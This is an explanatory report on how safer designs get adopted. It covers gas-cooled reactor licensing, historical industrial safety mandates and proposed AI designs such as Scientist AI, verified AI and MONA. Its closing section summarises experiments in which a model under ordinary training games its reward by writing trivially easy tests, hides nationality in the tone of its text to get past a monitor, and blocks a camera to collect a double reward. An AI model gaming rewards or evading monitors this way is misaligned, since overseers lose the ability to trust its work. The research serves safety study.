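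Amazon's involvement still matters because it gives an early buyer a share of the benefit that usually goes to later ones. Amazon owns part of X-energy, so it would share in the profits if other companies bought the reactor. It also has reserved places in the production queue and a promise of the best price X-energy gives anyone. A utility that bought one gas-cooled plant in 1992 would have had no such claim on later plants.

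A longer list of likely customers also spreads the development cost over more reactors. If X-energy needed to recover $2 billion from Dow's four reactors alone, it would have to charge more than $6,000 per kilowatt for development. Over all 144 reactors, the charge would be about $170 per kilowatt. Investors who expect the other customers to buy can justify paying for the first plant, but they will lose money if most of the options lapse.

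### Did new rules make the difference?

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale and to set an 18-month limit for deciding on applications to build and operate new reactors. Dow had applied for a permit in March 2025. The NRC formally accepted the application for review in May and issued the permit 18 months later, within the limit. X-energy had expected to wait until 2027.

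The order probably helped keep the review on time. But according to X-energy, the NRC chose the 18-month schedule because the application was complete and followed several years of discussions with NRC staff. The company also credits reforms that Congress had begun earlier. The comparison with the AP600, which took more than six years to win design approval, is somewhat unfair. Westinghouse was seeking approval of a finished standard design, whereas a construction permit can be based on a preliminary one.

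The NRC has adopted new licensing rules, called Part 53, for reactors of any type. An applicant has to show that the design's safety features will meet performance criteria, using some combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience. This should spare developers some of the work of deciding which light-water rules apply to a reactor without water. But Part 53 does not explain the Texas permit, because Dow applied under the older Part 50, as Construction Owners reports.

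The NRC reviewed the Xe-100 under Part 50 but used a newer method. The applicant identifies possible accidents, estimates how likely and how harmful each would be, and uses the results to decide which equipment must meet the strictest standards. A reactor that can cool itself without pumps may then be able to use ordinary commercial pumps.

Another new rule lets a company that wants to sell a reactor design cite the government's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor of the same design, and the evidence behind it, to show the NRC that the design's safety features work. The Department of Energy and the Department of War (the administration's name for the defence department) can authorise these demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) dates the rule to 22 October 2026.

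The executive order went further, stating that the NRC should look only at risks from the new commercial use and should not revisit those that the other departments had already addressed. Under the final rule, as the NRC explains it, applicants still have to show how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC requirements and account for any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the safety case. The rule could substantially help designs that cannot get a licence without a test reactor and cannot attract funding for one without a licence. It took effect 30 days after publication, too late to affect Dow's application.

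On this evidence, the new rules have made licensing faster and more predictable, but they do not explain why anyone wanted a licence. The NRC was already willing to consider gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors in the 1980s and 1990s, but those designs lacked a customer and someone to pay for the first plant.

### What happened when China built one

China built HTR-PM without waiting for a private customer. A group led by the state-owned utility Huaneng, with Tsinghua University and a state nuclear company, began construction in December 2012. The group connected the plant to the grid nine years later and put it into commercial operation in December 2023, after the first successful loss-of-cooling tests. It had hoped to finish in about five years, roughly the time it takes to build a large light-water reactor in China.

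The plant was expensive as well as late. Estimates vary, but the cost is often put at about $6,000 per kilowatt, at least twice that of a typical large Chinese light-water reactor. Much of the difference may come from building a single small plant with many untried components. But the cost was high even with China's experienced builders, state finance and government commitment to nuclear power, so American customers can't count on these conditions alone to make a first gas-cooled plant cheap.

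An early proposal for 18 more units on the same site did not go ahead. But in August 2024, the Chinese government approved a larger gas-cooled plant at Xuwei, in Jiangsu province, which will produce about 660 megawatts from several modules. It will stand beside two large light-water reactors and supply a petrochemical complex. The light-water reactors will produce most of the steam, and the gas-cooled plant will heat it to the temperatures the factories need.

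This arrangement suggests that the planners see the gas-cooled reactor as a source of high-temperature heat and still prefer light-water reactors for bulk energy production. HTR-PM shows that a government willing to absorb the cost can get a passively safe reactor built, but not that a company could sell one at a profit.

### What the buyers want

Dow's power and steam equipment at Seadrift is nearing the end of its life. Daniel Womack, who leads the company's carbon policy, said its replacement had to be "reliable, cost-competitive, and clean". After the permit was issued, another executive, Edward Stones, said Dow would judge the project by its competitiveness, its readiness and whether the company could afford the capital.

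The Xe-100's clearest advantage for a customer like Dow is heat. The reactor can supply steam at 565°C, compared with roughly 300°C for a light-water reactor. Wind and solar plants do not produce steam directly, and a gas boiler would not meet a company's climate targets without carbon capture.

The small output that counted against the older designs can be useful for industrial sites and data centres. A utility that needs 1,000 megawatts for its grid has good reason to buy one large reactor, but Dow has no use for that much power at one site. With four independent reactors, Dow could shut one down for repairs and keep the others running. X-energy says a data centre typically needs 300 to 1,000 megawatts, which one to three of its four-reactor plants could supply.

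Rising electricity demand has also become a reason to buy these reactors. X-energy's prospectus projects that American data centres will use about four times as much electricity in 2030 as they did in 2020. Amazon wants carbon-free power for its own centres, and may accept a high price if the alternative is waiting years for a grid connection. The Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) presents the Texas project mainly as a source of reliable power and industrial heat.

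Centrica is a partial exception. X-energy says the British company chose the Xe-100 for its safety as well as its heat. This is weak evidence that some buyers will pay more for safety, because it is the seller's account of the buyer's motives and Centrica has not yet committed any money to building a plant.

Fuel supply is a disadvantage for all these buyers. The Xe-100 needs uranium enriched to 15.5%, compared with less than 5% for a conventional reactor, and the United States has little capacity to produce such uranium for civilian use. The Department of Energy has allocated some to X-energy, and the company has signed contracts with two American enrichment firms. X-energy finished the main structure of its fuel factory in Tennessee in September 2026 and expects the factory to supply the first 11 reactors. Amazon's options alone would require several times as much fuel.

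### The developers' case for lighter requirements

Safety still helps sell a reactor indirectly, because a developer can use it to argue for lower costs elsewhere. The most important example is the emergency planning zone, the area around a plant where authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter the public. Conventional American reactors have a zone with a 10-mile (16-kilometre) radius. X-energy expects the Xe-100 to need only 400 metres. That would shrink the area from about 800 square kilometres to half a square kilometre, small enough to fit inside Dow's site.

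A buyer who wants steam needs the reactor close by, since steam loses heat and pressure in a long pipe. The smaller zone means the Xe-100 can be built in places where a conventional reactor would be hard to approve. The designers of the 1980s hoped to sell their gas-cooled reactor on the same grounds.

X-energy similarly argues that its reactor has less need for a massive concrete and steel containment because the fuel's coatings hold in radioactive material. It says the reactor needs fewer mechanical safety systems, and fewer people to run them, because the core can cool itself after a total loss of power. The company also expects to buy more of its components off the shelf.

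There is a good argument for this approach. Regulators designed many of the existing requirements to deal with accidents that develop quickly in light-water reactors. If the fuel in a gas-cooled reactor takes tens of hours to reach its limit, the authorities have much longer to respond. Without rules that account for this difference, developers of a safer design must pay to protect against hazards it does not have, and they lose one of the few financial rewards for building it.

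### The critics' case

The buyer may use the extra safety to justify saving money on other protections, so that the public gains little or nothing. Suppose a conventional reactor's core melts once in 100,000 years and its containment fails in one melt out of ten, so a large release happens once in a million years. If a new reactor has a serious fuel failure only once in 300,000 years, its core is three times safer. But if it has no containment to hold back the release, people nearby face more than three times the risk they would from the conventional reactor.

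The figures for a real gas-cooled reactor could be much better than these, and its releases would probably be smaller and slower. The case for a lighter building, though, depends on the fuel performing as well as its makers expect, and X-energy is still testing that fuel. The company said in its April prospectus that qualification was in its final stages, with samples under irradiation. The NRC has approved the method for qualifying the fuel, and the government's earlier tests provide much more evidence than the National Research Council's committee had in 1992. But the committee's basic objection still applies until X-energy can show that its factory makes particles of the same quality in large numbers.

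Lyman's criticism of the Xe-100 is a more specific reason for caution. According to an analysis he cited, the designers would have to cut the reactor's power by about a sixth to keep the fuel within its temperature limit if all the helium leaked out. The version in Dow's application still produces 200 megawatts of heat. Cutting the power would make the fuel safer, but Dow would get less energy from a plant that costs almost the same. X-energy may have better calculations by now, but the example shows how commercial pressure can use up a safety margin.

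Critics also object that the NRC's permit is "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*). An NRC licensing board had already agreed in February to hear challenges to Dow's application, according to Nuclear News' *Kentucky, X-energy collaborate on potential deployments*.

The NRC can answer that two-stage licensing is an old practice and that Dow may not operate the plant until it passes the second review. That is a reasonable legal defence, but a regulator will find it harder to demand a stronger building or a larger emergency zone once the owner has spent billions of dollars on a plant designed without them. The NRC did require changes to unfinished plants after Three Mile Island, but those changes made the plants more expensive.

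A cautious regulator could grant the concessions in stages. The first plant might keep a larger emergency zone and more staff until it had operated for several years and its fuel had performed as promised. Later plants could then have smaller zones and fewer staff. Dow would lose some of the savings that make the project attractive, so the government might have to pay for the extra precautions as part of the demonstration.

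## Which safer designs in other industries were adopted, and what got them adopted?

Railways, match factories and tanker fleets gave up dangerous designs after governments changed the rules for every competitor. A safer type of programming language is spreading through Google's Android system without any such rule, mainly because it also saves engineers time. Two American efforts to get safer chemical processes and table saws adopted have stalled.

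These designs differ in how far they remove the hazard. A match without white phosphorus is a substitution in Kletz's sense, a second hull is a passive barrier, and a saw that stops when it touches skin relies on an added safeguard. But in each case somebody had to pay for the change, and often it protected other people.

### Couplers and air brakes on American railways

In the 1880s, most American railway workers joined freight cars by hand, standing between the cars as they came together and fastening them with an iron link and a pin. People often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. In 1893, 310 trainmen died and 8,753 were injured while coupling or uncoupling cars, according to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). To slow a train, trainmen climbed onto the roofs and turned a hand brake on each car.

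An automatic coupler locks when two railway cars meet, so nobody has to stand between them. Air brakes let the driver stop the train from the locomotive. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railways had fitted his automatic version to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. Freight trains got air brakes later, partly because Westinghouse did not have one that worked on long freight trains until about 1887.

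Accidents gave the railways little financial reason to adopt safer couplers quickly. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before 1908. At that rate, the coupling deaths of 1893 cost the whole industry about $62,000.

A railway that acted alone also gained little, because companies exchanged cars and an automatic coupler works only if the next car has a compatible one. About a quarter of railway equipment had automatic couplers by 1893, so in a random mix of cars, only one coupling in sixteen would have had them on both sides.

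Railways generally opposed safety laws, citing cost and efficiency, while unions campaigned for them. Then several states passed conflicting rules, which gave railways a reason to want a single federal standard. In 1889 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, began publishing accident statistics. McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed something had to be done.

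The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required all cars in interstate traffic to have automatic couplers, and each train to have enough air-braked cars for the driver to control it. The deadline was January 1898, which the regulator later extended to August 1900. Each violation carried a $100 fine. A railway that broke the rule could also no longer argue in court that an injured worker had accepted the risk. A second act in 1903 required power brakes on half the cars in a train, and the regulator raised the share to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

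By 1908 coupling deaths had fallen to 198 a year and injuries to 3,116, although the railways employed 57% more trainmen. Per thousand trainmen, deaths fell from 1.7 to 0.7 and injuries from 49 to 11.

The law cannot explain the whole decline. Deaths dropped from 310 to 181 in the first year, long before the deadline and during a depression that reduced the workforce. Counting from 1894, the death rate fell by 38% instead of 59%. Aldrich also notes that railways began installing the equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety. On the Northern Pacific, at least 75% of freight cars had air brakes by 1891, according to notes published by Stanford University.

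However, the American death rate from coupling fell by 55% between 1889 and 1901, while the British rate fell by 21%, so a general improvement in railway work does not fully explain the American decline. The act probably sped up a change that some railways had already begun, and made the slower ones join in. Their joining was a large part of the benefit, because couplers work only in pairs.

### Matches without white phosphorus

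White phosphorus in match factories caused phossy jaw, a disease that destroyed workers' jawbones. Doctors in Europe had reported it by 1845. Manufacturers could make matches with red phosphorus instead, but many kept using white phosphorus for another half-century.

In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a London match factory that used red phosphorus, which was safer than white phosphorus, and paid around twice the usual wage. The factory lasted ten years before Bryant and May, a large manufacturer, bought it, according to The Matchgirls Memorial. High wages may have hurt the business more than the safer chemical did, but the factory's history hardly suggests strong demand for safer matches. Bryant and May did not announce that it would stop using white phosphorus until 1901, three years after a court fined the company for "systematic neglect".

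Governments had meanwhile started to ban white phosphorus, beginning with Finland in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. Under the Berne Convention of 1906, member countries agreed to prohibit both the manufacture and the import of white phosphorus matches. The import ban protected manufacturers who had given up white phosphorus against foreign competitors who still used it. The ban spread slowly. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, Canada joined in 1914, Belgium in 1922 and China in 1923, and each had five years before the convention took effect.

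The United States did not join the convention and used a tax instead. Doctors had assured the physician Alice Hamilton that American factories were too clean to cause phossy jaw, but the investigator John Andrews then found more than 150 cases, as Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) recounts.

In 1910 the Diamond Match Company patented a match made with phosphorus sesquisulfide, a safe substitute for white phosphorus. A ban on white phosphorus matches would then have given Diamond a great advantage over its competitors. President William Howard Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and it did in January 1911. In April 1912 Congress imposed a tax of 2 cents per 100 white phosphorus matches, largely because of a campaign by the American Association for Labor Legislation, according to the Bureau of Labor's *List of Industrial Poisons*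 (1912). The tax applied to matches made after 1 July 1913.

At that rate nobody could sell white phosphorus matches at a profit. American production ended, and the disease disappeared from the match factories. This is good evidence that the tax worked, though the free patent must have made the change easier, and some manufacturers might have switched anyway. The tax was high enough to act as a ban, so this case does not show whether a smaller one would have changed what manufacturers bought.

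### Double-hulled oil tankers

A single-hulled tanker has one layer of steel between its oil and the sea. A double hull adds a second layer with a space between the two, so a rock can tear the outer hull without releasing oil. In March 1989 the single-hulled *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons (about 42 million litres) of oil.

Tanker owners had little reason to pay for a second hull voluntarily. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) describes a market in which no company controlled as much as 5% of the supply and every ship offered much the same service, so an owner with a safer, more expensive ship would have struggled to charge more for a voyage.

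The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required double hulls on new tankers and tank barges in American waters. Owners could keep existing ships for a period set by each ship's size and age. Large single-hulled tankers had to leave those waters by 2010, or by 2015 if they had a double bottom or double sides. Helton (2014), in *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers*, notes that the last of them were by then at the end of their working lives. Because the phase-in was long, owners mostly paid for the safer design when they would have replaced the ship anyway.

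The act also raised the limit on tanker owners' spill liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of ship, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*. The owner of a 100,000-ton tanker could therefore owe $120 million instead of $15 million. Intertanko, the tanker owners' association, wanted hearings on the law's problems, and the White House budget office sent draft rules back to the Coast Guard for a cost-benefit analysis. But Congress had already put the double-hull requirement and its deadlines into the law.

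Congress mandated double hulls seven months before the National Research Council published the best comparison of the alternatives, a study of 17 tanker designs. Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC: Double Hulls Not a Sure Cure for Tanker Spills* (1991) reports that no design came out best in every type of accident, though the double hull was among the best values for money. Congress therefore chose a good design, but its mandate could have locked the industry into a worse one.

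The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, followed with its own phase-out of single-hulled ships, as Living Oceans describes. That made it harder for owners to move them to routes serving other countries.

These rules almost certainly caused owners to adopt double hulls. Their effect on spills is less clear. Between 1991 and 1995, no tank vessel spill in American waters exceeded a million gallons, and all vessels together spilled less than in earlier five-year periods. But the National Academies concluded that the double-hull rule could not explain the improvement. Many single-hulled ships were still in service, and tankers accounted for only about 10% of the oil spilled. Higher liability may have made owners more careful.

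Individual accidents provide better evidence. Those that the Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008 suggest that a double hull reduces the average spill by 62% on tankers and 20% on barges. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors oil shipping in Alaska, points out that a double hull doesn't prevent the accident.

### Safer processes in chemical plants

Chemical plants are harder to regulate in this way because no single design suits all of them. New Jersey and Contra Costa County, a refining area in California, instead require companies to review safer alternatives to their own processes.

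The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a national duty of this kind in 2017, repealed it in 2019 and brought back a stronger version in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to remove most of that version. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) sets out the history and the agency's reasons.

The 2024 rule required refineries and chemical manufacturers to look for safer technologies. About 660 sites also had to assess whether the inherently safer options were practicable and carry out at least one protective measure. These sites had a recent accident, were within a mile of another such plant, or used hydrogen fluoride to make petrol. But the measure did not have to change the process, so a company could comply with a passive barrier, or with alarms and procedures that gave equivalent protection.

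EPA's main objection in 2026 was cost. It estimated that these duties would cost the 660 sites about $209 million a year, while accidents at those sites caused about $278 million in damage a year. The duties would therefore have to prevent 75% of that damage to pay for themselves, and EPA knew of no data suggesting that they could. The agency also worried that changing a process might introduce new hazards.

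The calculation is reasonable within its limits, but it leaves out some kinds of damage, as EPA acknowledges. It also relies on accident data from 2014 to 2023, and ten years is too short to estimate the risk of a disaster like Bhopal.

EPA also argued that most plants were already safe. Reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before companies had to comply with the new duties. Yet the 660 sites the rule targeted, about 6% of registered facilities, had 35 of the 81 accidents in 2023. Some of that concentration arises because a recent accident was one way a site could qualify, but it still suggests that the rule covered the right sites.

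Refineries' use of hydrogen fluoride shows why companies resist changing a working plant. The chemical can kill at 30 parts per million, and refineries have successfully used alternatives such as sulphuric acid, but EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing one unit. If interest and repayment come to 10% of that sum a year, the refinery would pay $5 million to $90 million annually. Accidents at the 43 refineries concerned cost an average of about $3 million per refinery per year, so the typical refinery would lose money even on the cheapest conversion.

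However, six of the refineries accounted for 89% of the damage, or about $20 million a year each. A cheap conversion might have paid for itself at those refineries if the accidents involved hydrogen fluoride and the conversion would have prevented them.

New Jersey's results do not show whether such reviews work. In 2019 EPA found that places with similar rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. It later decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, zero to two a year, to support any conclusion.

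The national rule has not had a proper test either. Some states and industry groups challenged it in court, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, and the Office of Management and Budget lists its repeal as a proposed rule. Companies must comply by May 2027 unless EPA completes the repeal first. The proposal would require them to evaluate safer technologies only when they build new processes.

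### Memory-safe programming languages

Much of the world's system software is written in C and C++, where a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. An attacker may use it to take over the device. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code with such errors. Programmers can relax some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

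Memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, compared with an industry norm of 70% (Google, 2024). The share fell below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

Google achieved this by concentrating on new code rather than rewriting all of Android. As with the tankers, this avoided most of the cost of replacing things that still worked. By 2025, Google's engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

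Rust also made development faster. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of engineers. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since engineers may choose Rust for different tasks, and it leaves out what Google spent on training and tools. Still, it gives managers a reason to adopt Rust even if they care little about security.

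The security gain appears very large. Google found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. Vander Stoep calls this a more than 1,000-fold reduction. The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single bug and people have had less time to find faults in the newer code. Google fixed the bug before release, and one of Android's added safeguards would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

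The number of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors can also rise even as their share of all vulnerabilities falls. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single month's fixes. If memory errors caused 20% of those vulnerabilities, that would be about 40 in one month, more than the 36 that Google projected for all of 2024.

### The stalled rule on table saws

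SawStop's safety system, invented in 1999, stops a saw blade when it touches skin, before it can cause a serious injury. The National Consumers League, an advocacy group, estimates that table saw blades injure 54,850 Americans a year and that 4,000 of them lose a finger or another body part. It puts the cost at more than $4 billion a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*.

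In April 2003 SawStop's founders asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this protection on all table saws. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) records that the agency did not begin making a rule until October 2011. The agency proposed a rule in 2017, revised it in 2023 and withdrew it in September 2025, 22 years after the petition.

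Opponents objected mainly to the cost and the effect on competition. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, argued in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that CPSC had not properly estimated the burden on small companies. The Federal Trade Commission also recommended dropping the standard. When CPSC announced that it was withdrawing this and several other rules, its acting chairman complained of regulations that "impose unnecessary costs, and reduce competition".

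The objection about competition was plausible because the company asking for the mandate already sold the required technology. Diamond Match was in a similar position in 1910, but it gave up its patent before Congress voted on the tax.

The saw also lacked the commercial advantages of air brakes and Rust, because stopping on contact does not help it cut wood. A manufacturer that added the system would have raised its costs while competitors could keep selling cheaper saws. CPSC could have removed that disadvantage, but its rulemaking took so long that the agency's leadership changed before it was finished.

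### What separated the successes

| Safer design | Cost to the buyer | Policy | Time taken | Evidence that policy caused adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplers and air brakes | New equipment, partly repaid by higher productivity | Federal mandate with an extended deadline | 7 years from the law | Moderate, since some railways had started earlier |
| Safer matches | A new chemical, free of patent in the US from 1911 | National bans and a prohibitive US tax | 15 months from the US law to the tax | Strong |
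| Double-hulled tankers | A second hull, mostly when replacing a ship | US and international mandates with a long phase-in | About 25 years | Strong for hulls, weaker for fewer spills |
| Safer chemical processes | Up to $900 million for a refinery unit | Duty to review, and at some sites to act | US rule not yet in effect | Inconclusive |
| Memory-safe languages | Training and tools, then faster development | No mandate | 6 years for Android's share to fall from 76% to under 20% | None, since Google switched without a mandate |
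| Safer table saws | A more expensive saw | Proposed mandate | Withdrawn after 22 years | None, since no rule took effect |

Lower running costs were enough to get a safer design adopted in Android, and they helped on the railways. Safer tankers and matches had no such advantage, and laws stopped competitors from undercutting the companies that had switched to them. In these cases, no safer design that left its buyer worse off spread widely without a ban, a mandate or a prohibitive tax.

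Phasing in the mandates made them easier to accept when equipment was expensive and lasted a long time, but it also let some single-hulled tankers keep carrying oil in American waters for almost 25 years after the law passed. The tax on matches could work much faster because factories only had to change an ingredient. EPA's 2024 rule, by contrast, applied to existing plants, where a safer process might mean replacing equipment that still worked.

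The form of the law also seems to have mattered. Congress set the main requirements for railways, matches and tankers. The chemical and table saw rules came from agencies, so a new administration could propose to repeal or withdraw them without a vote in Congress. Railway workers had unions to press their case, whereas people injured by table saws had no comparable organisation. The size of the harm does not explain well which designs were adopted, since table saws cause about 4,000 amputations a year and coupling killed 310 trainmen in 1893.

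Six cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed, and the successful ones are famous partly because they succeeded. But the couplers, brakes and safer matches were in commercial use before the American laws that spread them, so Congress did not have to pay to build the first ones, as it has with reactors. Nobody had built a modular gas-cooled reactor when American utilities passed it over, so a mandate would have required them to buy a machine of unknown cost and reliability.

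## Which AI designs give up capability for safety, and how much?

Most AI designs proposed as inherently safer exist only as theory or small experiments, so their costs are at least as uncertain as those of the passively safe reactors were in 1992. The safety tax usually consists of extra computing power, lower scores and delay, but a safer design may also be unable to do some tasks at all. Spending more on computing can often make up for low scores, but it cannot restore an ability that the design excludes.

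These designs compete with ordinary language models that have safety training and added safeguards. Those measures also have drawbacks, which researchers have measured much better than the drawbacks of these designs.

### Scientist AI

Developers train most current language models to imitate human text and then reward them for answers that people approve of. Yoshua Bengio, who co-leads the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, worries that both steps can give a model goals nobody intended. It may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the text, or learn from the rewards to tell users what they want to hear. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, a non-agentic AI that answers a question by giving the probability that a statement is true.

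Before training, developers would rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations could appear as facts. But if a website says that a herb cures headaches, the data would record only that the website said so on a certain date. The Predictor then has to explain why the website made the claim. The possible explanations must include that the herb works, and might include that the website sells it. A user can later ask whether the herb works, instead of what a typical website would say about it.

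Training moves the Predictor's answers towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement should have given some starting beliefs and all the data. Developers fix the data beforehand. They must not reward a version of the Predictor, or choose it over another, because of what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Suppose the Predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, and publishing the forecast causes a run on the bank. The Predictor is allowed to anticipate the run, but training must not favour it for making its forecast come true.

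Separate, auditable code controls what the system releases. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the Predictor could also check other AI systems' actions and block harmful ones.

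The safety argument, which LawZero released in July 2026, concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers differ from the training target. Within a band, a Predictor is dangerous only if its mistakes form a pattern that lets the specified harm happen.

Suppose the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users would take 100 critical messages to each. The Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a Predictor with one blind spot may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. The formal result does not assume independence. It is a bound:

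chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were instead a billion, the bound would be 100% and would provide no guarantee.

The argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm requires a rare pattern of mistakes and training does not reward finding it. But they acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small. It is also hard to confirm from a system's behaviour that its training was consequence-invariant.

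The argument also assumes that the starting beliefs and the choice of data do not steer the Predictor towards harm, and that the Predictor stays safe over a long series of answers. Even with a perfect Predictor, many small risks that the guardrail accepts could add up. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the agents that developers might build around the Predictor.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is plausible for the Predictor alone because one training target serves both purposes. The complete system would still give up some capability. The guardrail may withhold useful answers. Averaging over several possible explanations, the more careful way of answering, takes more computing power than producing a single answer. The Predictor also cannot book a flight or run an experiment unless developers connect it to code that acts.

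Nobody has quantified these tradeoffs. Bengio and colleagues list what rewriting the data has to achieve, but they give no finished method and leave the experiments to future work. LawZero's *Research* presents theory and tests on existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, but no trained Predictor. LawZero has support from foundations and public research bodies, but its design is at an earlier stage than PIUS was in 1992, by which time engineers had demonstrated PIUS in the laboratory.

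### AI with mathematical guarantees

Another proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would let an AI system act only after a program called a verifier has checked a proof that the action is safe. The proof must show that, according to a mathematical model of how actions affect their surroundings (the world model), the action cannot cause anything the system's specification forbids.

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a tank 10 metres deep, and the specification forbids an overflow. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute and the pump takes two minutes to stop. If the AI always switches the pump off at 9.5 metres, the water can reach 9.9 metres at most, so the verifier accepts the plan. But the proof depends on the model being accurate. If heavy rain also fills the real tank, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no error.

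Engineers can write good models of pumps, computer chips and some kinds of software, but not yet of a patient's reaction to medical advice or a market's reaction to a new product. An AI that had to prove every action safe therefore could not take on work that depends on predicting such reactions. Even for tasks that can be modelled well, experts must first spend time writing and checking the model and the specification.

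The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a common language and platform in which researchers could maintain world models and specifications, and check proofs. ARIA has cancelled another part of the programme, which was to develop a general-purpose way for AI systems to use these tools.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives two reasons for the change of course. Frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to the tools. Countries had also become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should work only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple presents the improved tools as a component for the next generation of AI.

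ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. Some aim to contain AI agents or protect code on Android devices. This work may well make ordinary computers safer. We will learn less from it about how much capability a general-purpose AI would lose if it could act only with a proof, because ARIA dropped the part of the programme closest to that question.

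### Training agents without long-term rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Each action gets credit for both its immediate reward and the rewards that follow, so the agent can learn plans whose early steps are rewarded only later. Some of those plans involve cheating. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, removes the credit for later rewards and replaces it with an overseer's prediction of how useful each action will be. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

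- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes tests and then a program that must pass them. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6. Trivial tests earn only 0.8, but the program passes them all and earns 1. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total reward is higher (1.8 against 1.5), while MONA favours the thorough tests because it counts only the reward for the tests themselves (0.9 against 0.8).

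Farquhar and colleagues tried a task like this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so it earned a high reward even though its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced better programs, despite a lower recorded reward. The researchers had told the model to program badly at first, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

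In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each one using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities, then used the tone to decide. A monitor that read everything the model wrote did not detect this. MONA prevented it, and the model did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality. Its score was lower than under ordinary training, but the developers did not want the extra points that came from using nationality.

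The third experiment was a simple game on a grid. The agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks for a double reward, while the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to finish the task, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of planning lengths.

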